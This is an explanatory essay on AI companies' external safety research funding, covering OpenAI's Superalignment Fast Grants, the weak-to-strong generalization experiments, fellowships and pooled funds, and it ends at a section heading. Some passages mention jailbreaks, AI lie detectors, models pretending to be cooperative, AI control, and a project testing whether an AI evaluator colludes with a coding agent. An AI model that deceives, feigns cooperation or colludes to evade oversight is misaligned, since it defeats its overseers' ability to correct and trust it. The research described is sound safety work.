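# What AI Companies' External Safety Research Programs Reveal About Their Priorities

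## What are these programs, and how can they show a company's priorities?

Companies use external research programs to support research by people who are not their regular staff. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, the main corporate sponsors are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini). These companies give outside researchers money, mentoring, computing power or free use of their models.

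Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, reports that Google, Microsoft and Meta also pay for outside work through fellowships, residencies and university partnerships, though Google does not always brand its programs as alignment research. Waters adds that fellows typically have no direct authority over product releases, so a company can pay for research without committing to act on the results.

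Running a program also forces a company to choose among the many problems it can say matter. It has to set a budget, list topics, decide who may apply and turn some applicants away. Those choices are evidence of what the company wants, although the evidence is rougher than it looks.

### Four forms of support

The simplest form is a cash grant. In 2023 OpenAI, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million in *Superalignment Fast Grants* for research on keeping AI systems aligned and safe when they are much smarter than people. OpenAI named some research directions, let applicants propose their own projects, and promised them an answer within four weeks of the deadline. A company benefits from a grant fairly indirectly, through published results that its staff can use, more people who know the field, and some public credit for the funding.

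A mentored fellowship ties the researcher much more closely to the sponsor. Anthropic planned a pilot of 10 to 15 fellows for March 2025, and more than 200 people have since taken part. Anthropic chooses the fellows and also has a large say in what they study, because each fellow picks a project idea pitched by its researchers and shapes it with a mentor. The company gets work on its own agenda and several months to observe a possible employee. Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows went on to join the company full-time. OpenAI (2026) announced its own mentored fellowship in April 2026. Late in 2026, Anthropic opened a paid residency for senior people from other technical fields, such as professors and company founders, who work on problems that Anthropic researchers outline.

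API credits are prepaid use of a company's models through its programming interface, which lets a researcher's software send requests to a model. The company selects the researchers, who choose their own questions within areas it favors. OpenAI and Anthropic both award about $1,000 in credits. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, staff review applications once a month and receive thousands each month. The companies get studies of their own products by people whose salaries they do not pay, and each award probably costs them less than $1,000, since that is the retail price of the computing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers larger awards of up to $50,000, which researchers spend on Tinker, the company's service for further training of models.

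In a pooled fund, several donors contribute and one administrator runs the selection process. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, for example, dates from October 2023, and its donors are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. The Meridian Institute administered the fund at first. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, so the administrator is now an industry body that the four corporate donors founded.

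OpenAI has less control over the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute created. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces OpenAI's $7.5 million commitment to the fund and states that the money does not influence the existing selection process. Business Today (2026) dates the commitment to February 19. The institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers. A donor to a pooled fund like this gives up most of its control over which questions and researchers get funded, and shares the results with its rivals.

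Some programs mix these forms. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for proposals with three partners: the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The call awards ordinary grants of up to $300,000 in one tier and $1 million in another, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Google DeepMind helps set the topic but shares the call with funders that don't sell AI models.

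| Date | Sponsor | Program | Form | Announced size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropies (Frontier Model Forum) | AI Safety Fund | Pooled fund | More than $10 million in total |
| 2023 | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | Superalignment Fast Grants | Cash grants and student fellowships | $10 million in total |
| July 2024 (major revision) | Anthropic | External Researcher Access Program | API credits | Usually $1,000 per award |
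| February 2025 (reopening) | OpenAI | Researcher Access Program | API credits | Up to $1,000 per award |
| March 2025 (first cohort) | Anthropic | Fellows Program | Mentored fellowship | More than 200 fellows so far |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Grant to the Alignment Project | Share of a pooled fund | $7.5 million, in a fund of over £27 million |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Safety Fellowship | Mentored fellowship | Stipend and computing; no total in the announcement |
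| June 2026 | Google DeepMind and partners | Multi-agent safety call | Cash grants | Up to $10 million in total |
| August 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab | Safety research grants | Credits | Up to $50,000 per award |
| Late 2026 | Anthropic | Residency | Paid, mentored placement | Pay of $350,000–$500,000 a year, pro rata |

The last column mixes totals, awards and salaries, so adding up its figures wouldn't give a meaningful total. The figures are what sponsors announced, which can differ from what they spent.

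### The research areas

Alignment, the broadest term that recurs in these programs, means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. When OpenAI launched the Fast Grants, its standard tool for this was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers they rate highly. One question OpenAI suggests to applicants for credits is what objective, if any, a model is best understood as pursuing.

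Human feedback only works if the people giving it can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no human could reliably check for danger. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI on such tasks, often with help from other AI systems. For example, two models might argue for opposing answers while a person who knows less than either decides between them. Weak-to-strong generalization research addresses the same problem. Researchers train a capable model on labels from a less capable one, which stands in for human supervisors, and see whether the capable model copies the weaker model's mistakes or outperforms it.

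Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. One goal OpenAI proposed to applicants in 2023 was an AI lie detector that would check a model's internals for signs of dishonesty. Fellows at Anthropic have released a tool that draws attribution graphs, which partially map the internal steps a model took to reach a particular output.

A model is robust if it keeps behaving well when its inputs change. The change may be innocent, such as a typo or a rephrased question. Adversarial robustness concerns hostile changes, typically jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

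A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity. Two of the 11 grantees in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* illustrate different designs. SecureBio assesses whether AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can execute tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University compares how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. The difference in performance is the "uplift" that AI provides. Such evaluations measure a danger without reducing it, so funding them is different from funding research on oversight or robustness.

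### Revealed preference, and why a grant call is a poor case of it

The idea of inferring what people want from what they choose goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), he set out to explain demand without using utility, the inner satisfaction that economists had assumed but could not observe.

Suppose a shopper buys a bundle of goods *x* at prices *p* when a different bundle *y* would have cost no more (*p·y* ≤ *p·x*). In the vocabulary Samuelson later gave the theory, the purchase reveals a preference for *x* over *y*, because the shopper could have bought *y* instead. Samuelson required only that the shopper be consistent. If the same shopper buys *y* on another day, at prices *p′*, *x* must have cost more than *y* that day (*p′·x* > *p′·y*).

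To infer a buyer's priorities from a purchase, we need a budget that matters to the buyer, a definite purchase, and a known alternative that the buyer could afford but passed up. A call for grant proposals meets all three conditions only weakly.

The programs' budgets are small. At the rate Anthropic offers its residents, $10 million would pay for 20 to 28 people for a year, which is a minor expense for a company that trains frontier models. Companies don't need to deliberate much over minor expenses, so these programs reveal less about their priorities than larger expenses do.

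The topic lists are also open-ended, so they don't show exactly what research a company wants to support. OpenAI's 2023 list ended with "many other research directions", and the company welcomes proposals on unlisted questions for its credits program. Thinking Machines Lab calls its own list "non-exhaustive on purpose". A company can add a topic to such a list without committing to support any work on it. The awards are better evidence of its priorities because they show which work it chose to support.

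But awards are hard to interpret without knowing which proposals were rejected. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the 11 projects came from more than 100 proposals, and its announcement names only the winners. A fund that supports four biosecurity projects may give biosecurity high priority, or biologists may have submitted the best-written proposals.

Companies also do safety research themselves, so an outside program shows only what a company wants from outsiders. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are in a unique position to do work that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders are well placed to pursue conceptual, theoretical and exploratory ideas that may not fit any one organization's plans. If OpenAI divides the work this way, a topic could be missing from its outside funding because the company thinks it unimportant, or because it thinks the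 topic so important that its own staff should work on it. Anthropic describes its fellowship as work on some of its own highest-priority questions, so a topic's absence there is stronger evidence that the company considers it less important.

### Costly signals

A second economic idea helps with the suspicion that a program is mostly talk. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked how employers can tell able applicants from less able ones when everyone claims to be able. In a simple version of his model, a less able worker is worth 1 to an employer and an able worker 2. Schooling teaches nothing useful. An amount *y* of it costs a less able worker *y* but costs an able worker, who finds it easier, only *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

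A less able worker will skip school if 2 − *y\** < 1, that is, if *y\** > 1. An able worker will go if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, that is, if *y\** < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups correctly, even though school has made nobody more productive. This works only because school costs able workers less. If it cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and employers could not tell them apart.

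An expensive commitment is a credible signal only if it burdens an insincere company more than a sincere one. Ten million dollars costs about the same to a company that badly wants the answers as to one of equal size that wants a good headline, so the size of a grant is a weaker signal than it seems. Terms that are harder for an insincere sponsor to accept should be stronger signals, and giving up control over the findings is one such term. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports a commitment of this kind from November 2026, under which the research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive results. A sponsor that wants only good press risks unfavorable findings and gets nothing in return, while a sponsor that wants answers at least learns something. The signal isn't perfect, since a company that confidently expects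 flattering results would also accept this term readily.

### Four things to read in any program

The *topics named* are the easiest thing to read and usually the least informative, for the reasons above. A narrow list is more informative. All four priority areas in Google DeepMind's 2026 call concern the same problem, how large numbers of AI agents behave when they interact, and a company that only wanted to look supportive of safety would not need to be so specific.

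The *people and work excluded* are stronger evidence of a company's priorities, because they show what it chose not to support. Anthropic gives credits only for safety and alignment topics it considers high priority, and invites researchers in other fields to buy access. OpenAI's credits program also covers fairness, the effects of AI on society, and ideas from philosophy and cognitive science. But OpenAI is stricter about who qualifies. Its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* asks individual researchers for an active affiliation with a university or other research organization, while Anthropic takes fellows without a PhD or any published papers. Exclusions can also have practical causes. Anthropic says it needs several of its limits to keep a free, high-volume program sustainable, which is believable given thousands of applications a month.

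The form of the *money committed* and the amount per person matter as much as the total. Cash can pay for a salary or a rival's model, whereas credits buy only the sponsor's product. Comparisons within one company are especially useful because differences between sponsors can't explain the results. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over a four-month fellowship, which is sixty times the credits it usually awards to an outsider who proposes their own question. How the totals compare depends on how many credit awards Anthropic makes, but it gives far more per researcher to projects that its own staff pitch.

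Awards reflect the preferences of whoever selects the winners, which may be company staff or a government institute. When an institute selects them, the company's only choice is whether to contribute. A company's most independent funding is therefore the hardest to use as evidence of its research priorities, however much good it does.

### An invented example

Two hypothetical AI companies, Alder and Birch, each put $5 million into safety research and publish the same list of topics: scalable oversight, interpretability, robustness and dangerous-capability evaluation. Alder accepts only people with a post at a university or nonprofit, and their methods must work on models anyone can download. Birch accepts anyone, with or without a degree, who can spend six months at its office and agrees to study only Birch's models.

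Suppose that the same 100 researchers consider applying to both programs, each with one proposal. Thirty meet only Alder's rules, 20 meet only Birch's, 10 meet both and 40 meet neither, so Alder chooses among 40 proposals and Birch among 30. A professor who wants to compare interpretability methods across five developers' downloadable models can apply only to Alder, while an engineer between jobs who wants to break the safeguards on Birch's chatbot can apply only to Birch.

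The companies' topic lists are too similar to tell them apart, but their rules differ. Birch ruled out the professor's project even though it was on Birch's list and within its budget, which resembles Samuelson's shopper passing up a bundle he could afford. Alder did the same with the engineer. These choices suggest that Alder wants knowledge that works on any company's models, while Birch wants knowledge about its own.

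It is harder to say why Birch requires people to work in its office. It may be looking for future employees, or it may believe that researchers do better work sitting next to a mentor. If Birch later let people work from anywhere but still restricted them to its own models, its motive would seem less likely to be hiring and more likely to be an interest in its own product.

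## What did OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment Fast Grants fund?

The Superalignment Fast Grants were named after a research team at OpenAI, and that team's plans explain most of what the grants were for. OpenAI announced the team on July 5, 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team worked on aligning superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than people, which OpenAI believed could arrive within the decade. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

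The Superalignment team planned to align superintelligence indirectly. It wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, give that system a vast amount of computing power, and have it work out how to align smarter ones. People would still have to align the first automated researcher, and the team planned five strands of work toward that.

OpenAI opened the Fast Grants on December 14, 2023, five months after announcing its Superalignment team. It published the team's first paper, on weak-to-strong generalization, the same day.

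### The offer

OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. The grants lasted one to two years, according to a University of Technology Sydney notice. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applications closed on February 18, 2024, and OpenAI promised replies within four weeks of that date.

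Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people new to it. The team had made the same pitch to job candidates in July. Both invitations rest on OpenAI's view, stated on the program's page, that alignment is "a solvable machine learning problem". If that is right, a good machine learning researcher can contribute without first spending years reading about alignment.

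OpenAI asked little of grant winners. In its answers to applicants' questions, it requested a brief email every quarter and said it expected winners to make their results public at the end of the grant. It invited them to a Slack workspace with its researchers and planned to hold office hours, but assigned no mentors. It also hoped to pay the fellowship's computing money directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. OpenAI therefore had most of its influence when it selected the winners.

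The named topics follow the team's July agenda closely:

| Team's agenda, July 2023 | Grant announcement, December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Generalization from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't | Weak-to-strong generalization, first on the list |
| Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight |
| Automated interpretability | Interpretability, with an AI lie detector as one possible goal |
| Automated search for problematic behavior | Adversarial robustness, among "other research directions" |
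| Deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team's methods catch them | No direct match; "evals and testbeds" comes closest |
| No direct match | Honesty; faithfulness of a model's written reasoning |

The biggest omission from the grant announcement is the deliberate training of misaligned models, which OpenAI may have preferred to keep in-house. The announcement also leaves out the automated alignment researcher, which was central to the team's plan. Outside researchers could work on parts of that plan without endorsing all of it.

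The grant program and the weak-to-strong paper share people as well as topics. Five of the 18 contributors OpenAI credits on the grant announcement, including both team leaders, are among the paper's twelve authors.

### Who paid, and for what

OpenAI has not published how much of the $10 million came from it and how much came from Eric Schmidt. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher who helped set up the grants, thanked Schmidt for his support on launch day without naming a sum. Best of AI, summarizing TechCrunch's launch report, attributes "a portion" of the money to Schmidt. A commenter on Yadav's Effective Altruism Forum post about the grants gave the only specific figure, writing that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, and that OpenAI was publicizing and administering the program.

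The figure is plausible, but the comment cites no evidence for it and it remains unconfirmed. If the commenter was right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million, and someone else gave at least half the money for a program that carried only OpenAI's name.

The change in plans for the money is better documented. Collin Burns, the weak-to-strong paper's first author, previewed the work in a talk a few days before its release. In the transcript, also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, he announces more than $2 million in prizes for the best follow-up work over the next year, plus $7 million in grants for that topic and other areas of superalignment. According to a note above the transcript, the prizes were canceled and their money went into the Fast Grants. Together, the two sums come to a little over $9 million, which accounts for nearly all of the final $10 million.

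OpenAI had at first meant to reserve about a fifth of the money for weak-to-strong generalization. After the change, proposals on that topic had to compete with proposals on interpretability and other subjects. OpenAI still favored them, saying in its summary of its paper *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) that it was "especially excited" to support such research. Grants suit academics better than prizes do, since a prize pays only after someone else has funded the work.

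### The weak-to-strong experiment

In 2023 the team had no superhuman model to test its ideas on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used a stand-in, with a small model supervising a large one. For each task they did three things:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label a fresh set of examples. It got some of these wrong.
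2. They trained the large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this result the ceiling.

The outcome of the second step isn't obvious. The training pushes the large model to copy the small one, so it might copy the errors too. But the large model learned a great deal from its original training on text, and it may need the labels only to identify the task.

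Burns and colleagues scored the outcome by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 85%. If the large model reaches 66% after training on the small model's labels, its PGR is (66 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 0.24. If a better training method gets it to 80%, the PGR is 20/25 = 0.8. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the bad labels. The 60% and 80% are close to figures Burns gave in his talk, and the other two are invented for the example.

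The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing in its initial training as the smallest. The large models beat their supervisors in almost every case, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

On 22 standard language datasets, covering areas such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, the large models recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. The largest models often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. The third task, predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, was the nearest to real alignment work because OpenAI trained models on similar data to provide the reward signal for ChatGPT. Results were worst on this task, with the large models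 usually recovering only about 10% of the gap.

The most successful improvement Burns and colleagues tried was adding a term to the training objective that rewards the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. For chess, they used a chain of models, each labeling examples for the next size up, which worked better than having a small model supervise a much larger one directly. The chain helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all on preferences.

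For preferences, training the large model first on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment brought the total to 30–40%, but the researchers could only find that moment by checking against the correct answers, which nobody supervising a superhuman model would have.

OpenAI began its summary by saying that a GPT-2-level model could elicit "most of GPT‑4's capabilities", which is more optimistic than these results support. The statement is fair for the language datasets, but further down OpenAI acknowledged that the method didn't work on ChatGPT preference data, which Burns had said was arguably the setting the team cared about more.

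#### What the stand-in misses

Burns and colleagues acknowledged two ways in which their setup is easier than the real problem. One is that the large models in the experiment had never learned to imitate small models, and larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did. A superhuman model trained on human writing, however, will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, so it may easily imitate its supervisors.

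In an appendix, the researchers tested this worry directly by adding the small model's verdict to every question, as a remark like "I think this is correct", which made imitation trivially easy. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. This is probably the most worrying result in the paper, because it suggests that much of the encouraging evidence depends on the student being bad at imitation, and future models are likely to be excellent at it.

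The other weakness is that the large models' training text probably included similar questions with good human answers. A superhuman model's most useful knowledge might not appear in any text, which could make it harder to draw out. A side experiment gives more encouraging evidence on this point. An old image classifier, AlexNet, supervised a newer vision model previously trained without category labels, and the newer model still did much better than its supervisor.

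The wider plan needed further assumptions, which Burns and colleagues listed without vouching for them. One is that a model that has had only its initial training has no long-term goals of its own and so doesn't pretend to be cooperative. Another is that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman.

Later work has not settled the question. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) found that the supervisor's accuracy limits a strong model trained directly on its labels, because the strong model learns to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. The tasks may explain part of why this result is less encouraging than OpenAI's, since they included adopting a persona and solving math problems, while OpenAI had mostly used two-way classification. The paper proposes refining the weak labels using what the strong model already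 knows. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reported that current techniques, including refinement, still leave a substantial gap.

Weak-to-strong generalization suited a grant program for practical reasons that don't depend on these results. Burns told his audience that the experiments needed little computing power and felt more like ordinary machine learning than anything else in alignment did. OpenAI also released its code, so a professor with a modest budget could start within days. The topic may therefore have headed the list partly because outsiders could work on it, and its position doesn't prove that the team considered it more important than, say, scalable oversight.

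### The awards

OpenAI appears never to have published a full list of winners or its own count of applications and awards. Most public information about the grants comes from universities announcing the ones they won.

*Research Highlight*, from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), reports that Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton won a grant in April 2024 to study weak-to-strong generalization. They wanted to develop a theory of why a student model can outperform its supervisor and use it to design better algorithms. TTIC says the competition had 50 winners from 2,700 applicants. Clayton's University of Virginia article on a $200,000 grant to the computer scientist Yu Meng gives the same figures, so both institutions probably got them from OpenAI.

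Meng's project covers training on incomplete or inconsistently labeled data, updating a model's training as knowledge changes, and comparing training data made by people with data made by AI. The first part is close to the problem Burns and colleagues studied, but with messy human labels instead of labels from a small model.

At least one grant funded interpretability research. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research*, a group under Philip Torr won with a proposal built around doctoral student Constantin Venhoff's research agenda on the internal reasoning of language models. Oxford cites an acceptance rate below 2%, which agrees with the other universities' numbers of 50 out of 2,700, or 1.9%.

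WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* describes a $133,000 award to Chien-Ju Ho of Washington University in St. Louis. The article doesn't name the Fast Grants, but the award's size and subject fit the program. Ho studies when weak human supervision can improve a strong model. He compares this to chess, where a weak player may learn more from a slightly better player than from a world champion. A fifth piece of evidence is in the acknowledgements of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), where an author with the initials RS credits an OpenAI Superalignment grant. This shows that RS received funding, but not that OpenAI meant to fund governance research.

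By the universities' numbers, the average grant was $200,000, the same as Meng's, if OpenAI gave out the full $10 million in 50 awards. At most two grants could have reached the advertised maximum of $2 million, because 50 awards at the $100,000 minimum would already use half the money. Demand also far exceeded the budget. Even if all 2,700 applicants had asked for only the minimum, they would have needed $270 million.

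Three of the five traceable awards concern learning from weak or flawed supervision, as one would expect if the selectors shared the team's enthusiasm for it. But these five are only a tenth of the total, and they aren't a random sample, because universities have press offices to publicize awards and individual researchers and small nonprofits mostly don't. Li and Meng also chose to describe their work in the terms of the call that funded it, as grantees have good reason to do. Without the other 45 awards or any of the rejected proposals, it's impossible to tell how the selectors weighed one topic against another.

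### The end of the team

About a month after Li and Arora's award, OpenAI dissolved the team that had written the call, ten months into its planned four years. Sutskever and Leike had left in the same week of May 2024. On May 17, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported OpenAI's explanation that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping it separate.

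Leike gave a different account in public, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, supported the complaint about computing power with about half a dozen anonymous sources, who said the team never received close to 20%. They said its share came out of an ordinary quarterly budget and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Kahn also reports that after Leike announced his resignation, the company told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

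The sources disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman with Sutskever's vote and staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

Tech Brew, relaying an investigation by the New Yorker, later put the team's actual share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

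OpenAI had promised the 20% over four years without saying how much would come each year. One of Kahn's sources conceded that a small share in the early years and a large one at the end would have fit the wording. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, to which it expected many teams to contribute, so one team's share doesn't show whether it kept the promise. Still, OpenAI described the Superalignment team as its main bet on that problem, and a share of 1 or 2% is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the promise.

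Some of the research continued after the team dissolved. In July 2024 OpenAI published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), on using language models to find faults in the work of language models, a practical form of scalable oversight. Its acknowledgements thank Leike and Sutskever "for their vision of superalignment". Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested that safety researchers might do better inside the wider research organization than in a separate team, though he granted that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Departures continued, and by August nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

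The grants seem to have survived too. Clayton's article on Meng's grant, which a copy titled *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024) dates to September 2024, describes a project that had yet to begin. Oxford announced its award in November, six months after the team's end. So OpenAI apparently kept commitments made by people who had since left. It had also said it hoped to continue the student fellowship beyond the first year if things went well, but there is no public sign that it did.

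### A team's priorities or a company's?

The evidence suggests that the Superalignment team chose the topics. Its members wrote the call for proposals, put the subject of their own new paper at the top, and copied most of the rest from their own agenda. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's leadership had views on whether outsiders should study weak-to-strong generalization or honesty. The leadership decided that a program like this could use the company's name and some of its money, perhaps less than half of the $10 million.

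The refused requests for chips are much better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the grants. They are close to a textbook case of revealed preference, because computing power was scarce, other teams wanted it, and the people deciding knew what they were turning down. The grant money competed with very little. OpenAI seems to have kept its promise of grants to outsiders but not its promise of computing power to its own staff, which would have required giving up more.

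If Kahn's five sources are right, OpenAI launched the grants just as its own team's access to computing was getting worse. An outside observer in December 2023 who took the call as a sign of the company's growing commitment would then have mistaken a shrinking commitment for a growing one. The people who wrote the call almost certainly meant it, and for a team short of chips, paying academics to work on its problems may have been one of the few ways left to get more done.

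The Fast Grants arguably did reflect OpenAI's priorities in December 2023, since a company's priorities are those of its people, and the people behind the grants were then in charge of the subject. A call for proposals can be an honest statement of what a company's experts think important, but it is little guide to how long the company will keep agreeing with them. After Leike's resignation, Altman and his cofounder Greg Brockman promised "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn read this as a move toward testing the models OpenAI was then building, and away from theoretical work on more powerful future models. The Fast Grants had focused almost entirely on those future models.

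The OpenAI researchers who understood a grantee's proposal may leave before a two-year project produces results. One remedy is to give the money to an outside fund that a reorganization at the company can't affect, as OpenAI did with its later contribution to the Alignment Project. AISI, the UK institute behind that fund, chose the first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications.

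## What has OpenAI asked outside researchers to study since 2024?

OpenAI seems never to have held a second round of the Fast Grants. Since 2024 it has supported outside research through a fellowship, a gift to the UK-run Alignment Project and several smaller calls for research on single subjects. The nonprofit that controls the company has also started making far larger grants.

### The Safety Fellowship

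The nearest successor to the Fast Grants is the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. OpenAI announced it as a pilot on April 6, 2026, hours after The New Yorker published a critical investigation of the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Applications closed on May 3, and the fellowship runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027.

OpenAI invited people from computer science, social science, cybersecurity, privacy and human-computer interaction. It said it cared more about research ability, technical judgment and execution than credentials, though it required references. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff. By the end of the fellowship, they should produce substantial work, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

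OpenAI's staff have much more influence over a fellow's work while it is under way than they had over the work of Fast Grants winners, who worked largely on their own for one to two years. The fellowship's five-month term also favors projects that give quick results. A benchmark is about the right size, but a theoretical project like Li and Arora's for the Fast Grants would be hard to finish in that time. OpenAI said it especially wanted "empirically grounded" work.

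Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, an AI safety research center that also handles applicants' questions. OpenAI had tried some version of this arrangement with Constellation before it invited the public to apply in April. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists two OpenAI researchers, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, among the mentors for a cohort that started in January 2026, and says both took part through OpenAI's own safety fellowship program.

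OpenAI gives fellows API credits but no access to its internal systems, so they can't look inside its models.

Nearly three months into the program, there seems to be no public list of the fellows or their projects, so for now the topics OpenAI named are the main evidence of what it wanted researchers to study.

### The 2023 and 2026 lists

OpenAI named seven topics for the Fast Grants and seven for the fellowship. Only three carry over, one of them in a changed form.

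| Fast Grants, December 2023 | Safety Fellowship, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evals and testbeds | Safety evaluation |
| Adversarial robustness | Robustness |
| Scalable oversight | Agentic oversight (a partial match) |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | No match |
| Interpretability | No match |
| Honesty | No match |
| Faithfulness of a model's written reasoning | No match |
| No match | Ethics |
| No match | Scalable mitigations |
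| No match | Privacy-preserving safety methods |
| No match | High-severity misuse domains |

OpenAI presented the Fast Grants as funding for research on AI much smarter than people. In 2026 it instead asked for work on safety questions that matter for "existing and future systems" and didn't mention superhuman AI.

Agentic oversight means supervising AI agents. It overlaps with scalable oversight but is a slightly different problem. A person could easily judge many of an agent's individual actions, such as deleting a file or asking for a password, but an agent may take thousands of them, and the supervisor has to catch a bad one before it does damage. Such agents were barely in use in 2023, so part of the change in wording probably reflects a change in the technology.

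OpenAI didn't define the new topics. Privacy-preserving safety methods presumably include ways to detect dangerous use without having staff read people's conversations. High-severity misuse presumably covers areas like biological weapons and cyberattacks. The 2023 Fast Grants were about models that fail to do what people want. Misuse is the biggest conceptual departure from that work, because even a perfectly obedient model can help a criminal.

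The missing topics are limited evidence of OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI described its 2023 research directions at some length but listed the 2026 ones in a single sentence ending in "among others", so applicants could still propose interpretability work. The ban on internal access may also explain some of the omissions, since fellows working on interpretability would have to use models that anyone can download.

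### Topics that survive elsewhere

OpenAI staff still offer interpretability projects to outsiders through MATS, a separate program that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors. The main project areas in MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* include scalable oversight, interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned). Of the 18 OpenAI mentors on the tentative list, five list interpretability among their subjects and nine list AI control and monitoring. MATS doesn't date the list, but its emphasis on coding agents suggests it is recent.

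The projects are mostly about systems that OpenAI already runs. In one, a fellow might build an evaluator that approves or denies a coding agent's requests for wider permissions, then study whether the two collude. Others test defenses against people who open throwaway accounts to abuse a model. MATS lists "production-quality tooling" among the acceptable results, alongside papers and datasets. Fellows can also do more conceptual work on automated AI research and concentration of power.

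OpenAI's outside testing also includes interpretability. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is one of the four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026.

Weak-to-strong generalization headed the 2023 list, but neither the fellowship announcement nor the MATS list mentions it. The team leaders who promoted it left, and later research was discouraging. Either would be reason enough to drop it.

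### The gift to the Alignment Project

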